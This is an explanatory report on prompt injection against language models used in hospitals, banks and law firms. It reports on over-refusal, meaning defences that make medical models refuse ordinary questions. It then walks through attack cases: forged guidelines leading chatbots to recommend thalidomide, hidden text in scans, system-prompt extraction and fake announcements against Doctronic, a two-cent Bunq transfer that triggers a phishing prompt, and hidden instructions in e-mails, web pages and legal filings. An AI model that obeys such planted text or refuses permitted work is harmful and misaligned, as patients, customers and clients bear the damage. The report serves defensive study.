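# Language models in healthcare, finance and law: protection against prompt injection and its cost in response time

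## Prompt injection, and how a deployed language model handles a request

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment and adding it to the passage so far. Hospitals, banks and law firms use these models to summarise letters, answer customers and search documents. Much of the text the models process comes from outside the organisation, such as a referral from another clinic, the reference line on a payment, or the files an opponent hands over in a lawsuit. Whoever writes that text can attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to change what the model says or does, without having authority over the model.

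### The path of a request

A hospital might use a model to sort incoming referrals. A clerk in the cardiology department opens a letter from a family doctor and asks how urgent the case is and which clinic should see the patient. Before the model runs, the hospital's software assembles a longer text around that question. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language from the operator (the organisation that runs the system, here the hospital). These instructions cover what the assistant is for, how it should answer and what it must not disclose. The clerk's question follows. The software then fetches the letter, the patient's earlier records and the hospital's triage rules, and adds them to the text. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation. A diagram of a financial assistant in NIST (2025), from the United States' standards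 institute, shows the same arrangement, with a short system prompt, the conversation so far and passages from company reports.

The model may next produce a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a request for ordinary software to do something, such as look up free appointments or send a message. The software runs the call, adds the result to the end of the text and passes all of the text back to the model. A model that works through a task in several such rounds is called an agent. When no further call is needed, the model writes its answer, which usually appears on the clerk's screen piece by piece as the model generates it.

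Each round can bring in more untrusted text, meaning anything that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows, and warns that each gives attackers another way in. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant and points out that a planted rule, once saved to memory, can return in a later session as trusted guidance, with nothing to show that it came from an untrusted source.

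### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives the system prompt, the question, the letter and the search results as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Markers label each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give the operator's text the most authority and the user's text somewhat less, and to treat tool output as information only. No mechanism enforces this ranking. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that a model settles conflicts between instructions by "learned heuristics rather than hard constraints".

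*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows more clearly how weak the role markers are. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the marker left. They then gave the model text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have put the probability of "user" near zero, but it put it between 76% and 88% across four models. The wording, which an attacker controls, had more influence than the label, which the operator controls. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time where the planted command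 registered least as user text, and 70% of the time where it registered most. The four models were openly available and had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model represents a word the same way whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a design that rotates the numerical representation of everything labelled as data, so that the model processes data and instructions differently from the first step. According to the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B executed 49.1% of planted instructions in its ordinary form and 5.7% with ASIDE.

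Even a model that could always identify the source of each sentence would face the harder problem of deciding which requests to follow. A referral letter legitimately contains many requests, such as to repeat a blood test or copy the result to the practice. The assistant should report these requests if the clerk asked for a summary, but treat them as commands if the clerk asked it to do what the family doctor wants. Chang and colleagues make this point more generally and add that the sender also matters, since a request for confidential details may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. The letter alone is therefore not always enough to determine whether it contains an injection.

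### The comparison with SQL injection

NIST describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar to the one behind SQL injection, an older attack, because in both cases data and instructions travel through the same channel. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs it.

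Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the value separately. The database has already fixed what the command does, so nothing a visitor types can become part of it. On 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting the same for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two attacks look alike but calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests a fix that does not exist. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no separate slot for untrusted text. Marking the data, training the model to prefer the operator's instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add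 a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

David C prefers to treat prompt injection as another old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model, on this account, is "inherently confusable", so the operator has to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack and accept that some risk remains. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

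Developers have since greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a resistance rate of 99.79% against instructions planted in third-party content, up from 96.23%, in the company's own automated tests. About one attack in 480 still worked, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the input. OpenAI had written, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

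### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaking and error

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. A bank customer might tell the bank's service assistant to ignore the rules on refunds or reveal its confidential system prompt.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads and doesn't need access to the system itself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described this in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), a few months after the term "prompt injection" was coined. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it read the page. They also listed e-mail as a route, along with text that an unsuspecting user copies from an attacker's site and pastes in. David C gives the example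 of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. An attack on the Dutch bank Bunq's assistant showed that a bank transfer can also carry an injection. The person harmed is often a legitimate user who did nothing unusual.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained in March of that year. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by aim. A jailbreak tries to get past a model's safety training and obtain prohibited content, and the attacker is typically the user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes a finer distinction between jailbreaking and direct injection. Direct injection breaks a rule set by a particular operator, while a jailbreak asks for something the model should not supply in any setting, such as help with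 weaponising a pathogen. Usage varies, however. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks", so readers need to check which attacks a published figure counts.

For a hospital or a bank, the practical difference is who the attacker is. An operator can identify its own users, log what they type and suspend them, but it has no such control over the author of a letter.

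A language model can make harmful mistakes without an attacker. It may misread a dose or cite a court case that does not exist, and the patient or client may suffer just as much as from an attack. Testing on everyday work can estimate how often these errors occur, but not how often an attack will succeed, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails and reuses them. A model that is right 99% of the time on normal referrals may therefore fail every time on a letter written to mislead it. The injected text need not be phrased as a command. A false test result is prompt injection if someone plants it to move a patient up the queue, but not if a family doctor mistyped it.

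### What makes a use high-stakes

A hospital can use the same model to draft its newsletter and to sort its referrals, but only the sorting is high-stakes. Four features raise the stakes, and a use may have any number of them. The harm may be severe or hard to undo, as with a wrong drug or a payment that has left the account. The system may have access to confidential records, so an attack can expose information about people who took no part in the exchange. The organisation may owe a legal duty of care, even when software does the work. Finally, someone may rely on an answer they cannot check. A patient, for example, cannot tell that a summary left out an allergy.

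Many of the tasks the three sectors want to automate have several of these features. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that lets an agent prepare payments goes beyond that advice.

### How to read the measurements

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The rate also depends on the attacker. On one set of indirect injection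 scenarios against GPT-5.1, human testers succeeded in 13%, while GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, succeeded in 84%. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises to beat the particular defence in use.

A low attack success rate can also hide damage. Suppose a model is translating a witness statement that contains a planted instruction. It can obey the instruction, translate it like any other sentence, or leave it out. Leaving it out counts as a success for the defence, but makes the translation incomplete. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguished these outcomes by planting text that the task needed. In one case the model had to list the universities in a document, and the planted sentence was a question about one more university. If the model answered the question, it had obeyed. If it added the university to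 the list, it had treated the sentence as data, and if it did neither, it had dropped the sentence. Across 1,168 examples, none of the 48 combinations of model and defence did well at both resisting planted instructions and preserving the text. The most secure combinations avoided obeying 99.3% of the time but preserved only 71.0% to 73.9% of what they should have kept.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check wrongly flags or blocks. It matters most for screening models, which are separate, usually small models that label text as safe or suspicious. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the rate seems low. If a screening model with a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 letters, ten of them malicious, and catches all ten, it also flags about 100 harmless letters. About nine in ten of its alarms are then false, and each false alarm may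 keep a patient waiting.

Protection also slows responses. Latency is the time between a request and the response. Time to first token is the time until the first piece of the answer appears on the screen. If an assistant takes twelve seconds to finish an answer but shows its first words after one, it feels quick to someone reading along. But a payment that cannot go out until the agent has finished is delayed by the full twelve seconds.

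Averages conceal the slow cases, which is why engineers report percentiles. The 95th percentile latency is the waiting time that 95% of requests do not exceed, and the 99th percentile is the same for 99%. Suppose that of 100 requests, 90 take 2 seconds, 7 take 8 seconds and 3 take 30 seconds:

| Measure | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Average | 3.3 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 8 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 30 seconds |

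A system that took 3.3 seconds every time would have the same average but no 30-second waits. With the uneven system, a doctor who makes 20 requests in a day has a 46% chance of at least one 30-second wait, if the slow cases occur at random.

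## Attacks on medical systems

A medical assistant is useful because it reads many sources, but any of them could contain an attacker's instructions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into Epic, its record system. The assistant drew on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. In the five months after the hospital opened it to all departments, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now also connects to Epic (Bruce, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, 2026).

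### How untrusted text reaches a medical model

| Route | Who could write the text | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Patient message | The patient, or anyone using the patient's account | The wrong place in the queue, or a false history in the summary the doctor reads |
| Referral letter | The referring practice, someone impersonating it, or a patient who alters the letter | A wrong judgement of urgency, or a leak if the assistant can search other records |
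| Copied note | Whoever wrote the original, perhaps years ago at another hospital | A false statement that reappears under a colleague's name |
| Retrieved literature | The author of a paper or web page, or anyone who can edit the hospital's guideline library | A wrong dose or a missed warning for every patient whose case calls up the document |
| Image | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file or disc | A missed tumour |
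| Browser extension | Its developer, or whoever has taken it over | A question altered before it reaches the model |

Clinicians often copy passages from one note to the next, which removes the evidence of where a sentence came from. A line planted in an outside letter can end up in a hospital doctor's own note, where the next reader has little reason to doubt it. A poisoned guideline reaches the most people, since the software may fetch it for any patient with the condition it covers, and the attacker doesn't need to know who those patients are.

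*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary data tampering, including SQL injection, can lead to prompt injection, because an intruder who can change a stored record can change what the model reads. Systems in which several medical models exchange messages, the subject of *The Model Knows Better* (2026), give attackers another route, since one model's output becomes the next one's input.

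Researchers have tested some of these routes much more than others. The experiments below placed injections in typed messages, images and retrieved documents, but not in referral letters, so the table's row on referral letters is inferred from how the software assembles its input.

### Dangerous advice in a chat

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether an injection could make a chatbot recommend a harmful treatment to a patient. They published the study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. They wrote 12 scenarios, including a pregnant patient with nausea and a patient with a severe cough. Each scenario had six turns, in this order: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the model's main recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice.

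The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without an injection. That gave 216 dialogues, 108 with an attack and 108 controls. A program added the injected text to the patient's message at turn three. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model recommended something unsafe or contraindicated at turn four.

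They used two kinds of injection. The first, which they call context-aware, worked the patient's details into a plausible case for a doubtful treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes or the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The second used fabricated meta-analyses or guideline extracts, attributed to reputable sources, to support treatments that a model would normally refuse to suggest. One was thalidomide in pregnancy, which causes severe birth defects.

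The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the harmful recommendation every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Only 4 of the 108 control dialogues contained a harmful recommendation at the same point, so the injections clearly caused nearly all of the harmful recommendations. The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but this figure seems to have been swapped with the one for the next category down. Based on the paper's list of scenarios, the rate should be 93.3% (42 of 45).

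At turn six, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). It persisted in more than 80% of dialogues with the OpenAI and Google models and in 39% with Claude 3 Haiku. It also persisted in 18 of 36 attacked opioid dialogues, but 10 of 36 controls ended with mildly inappropriate opioid advice too, so the attack explains only part of the opioid total.

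In October 2025 the same team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five runs each. The injection succeeded in every run on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the control runs produced the recommendation. Larger models were therefore vulnerable too, but five runs per model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 48%.

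In the main experiment, the program attached the injection to the patient's message just before the model received it, so the model could easily treat the text as the patient's own words. An injection hidden in a referral letter would probably be less effective, because in role experiments by Ye and colleagues, planted commands worked far more often when the model treated them as user text.

The follow-up did supply a mechanism, in which malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, rewrites the message before it is sent. But an attacker with that much control could also rewrite the model's answer before the patient sees it, without having to fool the model. Fooling the model does have an advantage, because the model will then produce fluent, tailored justifications when the patient asks further questions. No clinician reviewed the answers in either experiment,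 so the results apply best to a patient who consults a chatbot alone.

Developers have since replaced all six models, and newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, resist prompt injection better on other tests. But OpenAI tested that model against planted instructions, while much of what Lee and colleagues planted was false evidence. A model may ignore every command in a document and still accept a forged guideline, especially if it cannot look up the original.

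### Instructions hidden in scans

Models that interpret images can also read writing inside them, so a scan can carry an injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. These included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. The researchers asked four models to describe each image and planted an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown just before. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more tumours than they did without the injection:

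| Model | Tumours missed without an injection | Tumours missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The left-hand column shows that the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the tumours even without an attack, although the researchers had chosen tumours that looked highly suspicious. These models, all from 2024, were not fit to read scans. The experiment is better evidence that this attack route works than of how often it would work on a current system.

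The attack is most worrying when the text is hard to see, because a radiologist would notice large white letters across an image of a liver. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of tumours with faint text, compared with 58% with large, clear text.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried to defend the models by telling them to answer ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of tampering, and by doing both. None of these defences worked on three of the models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction alone cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

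An attacker would not need access to the hospital's network, because hospitals routinely receive images from outside providers, sometimes on an unprotected disc. Hospitals also cannot simply reject images that contain writing, since scans often carry the patient's name or a marker showing left or right.

### Poisoned documents and the harm they cause

The chatbot and image studies both measured how often the attacker got the intended answer, but not how much harm each answer would cause. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that grades this harm. It also compares direct injection with indirect injection through a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update.

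MPIB contains 9,697 cases, which the researchers made from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Most are harmless or borderline. In 644 cases the attack is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a retrieved document. The researchers kept about a tenth of the cases for testing, so each result below is based on 67 attacks in questions and 64 in retrieved documents. They tested 13 open-weight models, all now old, including several trained for medicine.

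A judge model graded every answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that score 2 or more, which means at least moderate harm. The clinical harm event rate is the share that score 3 or more, which means severe harm. The difference between the two rates is the share of attacked cases that score exactly 2.

Qwen 2.5 72B, a general-purpose model, gave at least moderately harmful answers in 77.6% of direct attacks and severely harmful ones in 65.7%. For retrieved attacks, the rates were 53.1% and 7.8%. The researchers explain that a direct injection usually demands a concrete decision, such as a dose or a level of urgency, so complying is already dangerous. A poisoned document more often changes how the answer frames or cites the evidence, which can mislead a doctor but is less likely to injure a patient immediately.

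The benchmark has five defence settings:

- **D0** has no added defence.
- **D1** adds a passage to the system prompt that ranks the operator's instructions above retrieved text.
- **D2** uses a small model to rewrite the user's question, keeping the clinical content and removing commands.
- **D3** uses a small model to neutralise instructions in the retrieved documents, and so does nothing against direct attacks.
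- **D4** combines D2 and D3, and cleans the documents more or less strictly depending on how suspicious the question looks.

The results for two of the models vary considerably with the model and with where the attack arrives. The last column of each group gives the share of harmless questions that the model wrongly refused.

| Setting | Qwen 2.5 72B: severe harm, direct | Qwen: severe harm, retrieved | Qwen: wrong refusals | Meditron 70B: severe harm, direct | Meditron: severe harm, retrieved | Meditron: wrong refusals |
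|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 65.7% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 53.1% | 16.0% |
| D1 | 67.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 98.5% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| D2 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 89.6% | 45.3% | 17.0% |
| D3 | 65.7% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| D4 | 56.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 37.5% | 33.6% |

Rewriting the question helped most against direct attacks on both models, but a hospital could not accept even its best result, 50.7% on Qwen. On Meditron, a model trained for medicine, the combined defence reduced severe harm from poisoned documents by about 16 percentage points but doubled the number of ordinary medical questions that the model refused to answer.

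A defence can reduce severe harm without reducing the number of successful attacks, or the reverse. On MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, the combined defence cut severe harm from 17 of the 64 retrieved attacks to 6, while successful attacks rose from 36 to 37. The defence had mostly turned severe errors into moderate ones. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the stronger system prompt cut successful attacks from 38 to 29, but cases of severe harm rose from one to two. A hospital that chose its defences by attack success alone would have adopted the stronger prompt for Qwen and rejected the combined defence for MedGemma, despite the large reduction in severe harm.

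The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In about 27% of the judgements on attacked cases, the judge model's output was unreadable, and the benchmark counted those answers as harmful. The absolute rates may therefore be too high, and a defence could seem to reduce harm merely by making the judge's output easier to read. Two other models re-graded the answers to retrieved attacks, and their verdicts on whether the harm was severe matched the main judge's only 75% to 79% of the time. The tests of retrieved attacks also assume that the poisoned document has already reached the model. An attacker would first have to get it into the library and make the search software select it.

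### A dishonest supplier

Hospitals and patients often use assistants that someone else has built, and they rarely see the system prompt. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what a dishonest builder could do by adding a malicious line to the system prompt and running the tool on notes from 200 real hospital stays. GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 88% of the patients without the added line and for 6% with it. Its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%, and of MRI scans from 30% to 94%.

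This case is borderline prompt injection because the builder controls the prompt, although the hospital never agreed to its contents. It is also harder to fix by improving the model. The added line has the authority of the system prompt, so a model that follows system prompts more faithfully will follow this line too. This may be partly why GPT-4o resisted no better than the older GPT-4.

The builder can also tamper with the model's training. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples with harmful answers, it recommended the vaccine for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% for a copy trained on clean examples. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, a copy trained to suggest the dangerous drug combination scored 80.2% and its clean equivalent scored 80.8%, so a hospital that checked only exam performance would not have noticed the tampering.

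Rewording prompts before the model saw them lowered the success rate of the malicious instructions by an average of 33 percentage points on GPT-4o, but by fewer than 6 on Llama 3.3 70B. Against the training attack on GPT-4o, rewording lowered the success rate by 43 points, but by only 10 when the attacker had also used reworded prompts in the training. As more practical measures, the researchers recommend making all prompts visible to users and taking specially trained models only from trusted sources.

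### The test of Doctronic

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals, in a pilot with the New York company Doctronic (MedCity News, *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, 2026). Within days, the British security firm Mindgard was testing Doctronic's public chatbot. It describes those tests in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. Mindgard sells tools for testing AI systems, so it has an interest in striking results, but it published enough detail to make its account credible.

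Mindgard's testers attacked the chatbot by direct injection. They first got it to disclose about sixty pages of its system prompts, then typed in fake announcements from health authorities, dated after the model's training data ended. The chatbot accepted them. It repeated false claims about vaccines, gave instructions for making an illegal drug, and treated triple the usual starting dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, as the standard.

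The manipulated chat also affected the structured case summary that Doctronic sends the doctor before a video consultation. The summary recommended the tripled dose as the system's own clinical advice, with no sign that the patient had supplied the figure. Doctronic also stored the summary and added it to the system prompt in the patient's later chats. The false dose therefore came back in a new conversation without a second attack, which is the copied-note problem in a product that people use. Mindgard did not request a prescription or involve a real doctor, so it is not known whether a doctor would have caught the error.

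Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Doctronic's support system closed the case two days later, and closed it again after Mindgard objected that the problem remained. Mindgard published the findings on 3 March.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the Utah pilot. He said the pilot system identifies medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, works from a fixed list of 190 drugs and checks doses against outside databases. He also told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026) that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or note contains. Mindgard told MedCity News that it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

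If Pavelle's description is accurate, it answers the most alarming part of the test, because the pilot's limits are set in ordinary software and nothing a patient types can change them. Patients can still give false information about things only they know, such as side effects or whether the drug is helping, but they can lie to human doctors about those too. The description does less to resolve the problem of misleading summaries, because a doctor who reads one may act on it outside the pilot's limits.

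After reviewing the findings, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, explaining in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

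That was still true seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's doctors had agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. This is encouraging about ordinary errors, but the figure comes from ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure resistance to attack. In the second phase, Fierce Healthcare reports, the company will check a 10% sample of cases. If the sample is random, a manipulated renewal will have a 90% chance of going unchecked.

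## Attacks on banking assistants and legal document tools

Mindgard's testers typed their false claims into Doctronic's chatbot themselves. A bank's assistant also processes text from strangers, because anyone with a customer's account number can send a transfer and write in its description field. Law firms also face this problem, and much of what they read comes from an opponent who wants their client to lose.

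### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers questions about the customer's account. The security firm Blue41 found that a single small transfer could turn this assistant against the customer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, set out the attack. This is Blue41's own account, which it published as a case study of its work, so it has an interest in making both the flaw and the repair look impressive. The attack ran as follows:

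1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and writes the injection in the description. The attacker needs no access to the customer's phone and no further contact.
2. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The bank's software fetches the transactions, including the attacker's, and adds them to the model's input.
4. The model treats the description as an instruction and asks the customer to log in again, in what looks like a routine security request from the bank.

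A customer who complied could have given the attacker their login details. Blue41 ran the attack as a controlled demonstration of a flaw, so it is not evidence that a theft occurred.

The message was more convincing than an ordinary phishing e-mail because it appeared in the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions. Banks often tell customers who receive a suspicious message to ignore its links and open the app instead, but this advice does not help when the message is in the app.

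The attack is also cheap, since sending two cents to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200. The attacker would need all their account numbers. Every transfer also records the sending account, so the bank could trace such a campaign more easily than a batch of e-mails. But a transfer stays in the account history, and its text can reach the model again whenever a question brings up that entry.

Bunq already had filters. Such filters flag crude injections with high confidence, but Blue41's text avoided the usual telltale phrases and read like ordinary transaction data. A filter that checks only the description misses the danger, because the text became harmful only when the software placed it beside the customer's question in the input of a model that answers customers on the bank's behalf. People also write almost anything in description fields, including invoice numbers, jokes and reminders,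 so a filter strict enough to stop Blue41's text might also flag many legitimate payments.

Blue41 and Bunq discussed several changes, including passing fewer untrusted transaction fields to the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers and monitoring for unusual output. They then tested the measures Bunq had put in place and concluded that the flaw was gone. The test is good evidence that the measures stop the known attack, but weaker evidence that they stop one worded differently. Withholding transaction descriptions is probably the most dependable of these measures, since text that never reaches the model cannot influence it. The assistant can report a balance without descriptions, but it needs them if the customer asks what last month's €40 payment was for.

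The demonstration ended with a message, so the attack still depended on the customer believing it. Vissers and Van hamme warn that the risk grows with what the assistant can do. If it can prepare payments, a planted instruction could replace the payee's account number, and the customer might approve the payment after checking only the name and the amount. If it can also send payments without approval, nobody has a chance to stop the transfer.

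Attacks can reach a bank's assistant through transfers, and Vissers and Van hamme also list merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents, e-mails and staff notes on customers.

### What criminals have tried

Security companies have found criminals using prompt injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would find them, and hid instructions where software would read them but people wouldn't see them, such as off-screen or in a page's metadata.

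One page was disguised as documentation for a Python library. Its planted text instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave steps for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text instructed agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

Zscaler ran its own agent against the two sites with 26 different models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. The payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, so they show that the criminals' page could work on some models, but not that any real user's agent paid.

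Phishing e-mails now also carry prompt injections. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research that the security company Barracuda published in October. One e-mail combined a password-protected attachment, meant for the human recipient, with a hidden instruction for any assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the e-mail, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent.

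In another of Barracuda's examples, a hidden block in an invoice e-mail instructed the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. If an employee carried out the task, the next payment would go to the attacker. Criminals have long sent false changes of bank details by e-mail, but this injection puts the request in the assistant's summary, where it looks more trustworthy than in a stranger's message.

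Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

These reports are evidence of attempts, but Mascellino's two accounts name no victim and no sum lost, and Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign it described was. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Losses would be hard to prove even if they were happening. A customer who enters a password on a fake page will report phishing, and an employee who pays the wrong account will report invoice fraud. Unless someone has kept the assistant's input and output, an investigator may never learn that an injection led to the mistake.

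### Why legal documents are different

A bank can withhold some payment descriptions from its assistant without making it much less useful, but a lawyer has to read what the other side sends, and the other side often has a motive to mislead.

Omissions can also cause harm. If a tool leaves one clause out of a contract summary, the client may sign away a right without knowing it. Defences that delete suspicious text are therefore risky, because an opponent who wants a page overlooked could plant an obvious injection on it so that the filter deletes the page.

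Legal tools also hold privileged material, confidential communications between lawyer and client that the other side normally has no right to see. A firm may keep its advice to the client in the same system as the opponent's documents. If an injection in one of those documents leaks the advice, the opponent could learn which arguments worry the firm and how little the client would accept in a settlement.

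Hidden text works because software can read text in a file that a lawyer can't see on the page. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of a Brazilian state bar, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most AI systems extract the characters stored in the file and mostly disregard their colour, size or position. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model like any other text. Sagin adds that attackers can also put text outside the visible page, beneath an image or in the file's metadata. Software that reads only an image of the page would miss white text, but few legal AI tools work that way.

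The Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel raised the possibility of hidden instructions in November 2025, before any American case had come to light. His *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* points out that text found by a search but not visible on the page may be a scanning error. A firm that finds such text therefore cannot assume that its opponent cheated.

The effects of prompt injection on legal document tools are hard to spot. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), guidance to Brazilian courts from the National Council of Justice, lists distorted summaries, omitted arguments and changed priorities as possible effects. The council warns that a summary can look impartial even after a hidden instruction has influenced it. Software can't find an omitted argument by searching the answer, as it can with a leaked password.

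### Contract review

Suppose a supplier returns an 80-page draft contract, and the buyer's lawyer asks a model to list every clause that departs from the firm's standard terms. The supplier has hidden a sentence beside the limit on its liability, saying that the clause is the agreed standard wording. Like the forged medical guidelines, this sentence is a false statement rather than a command. If the model accepts it as true, it leaves the clause off the list, and the lawyer sees eleven departures instead of twelve, with no sign that one is missing.

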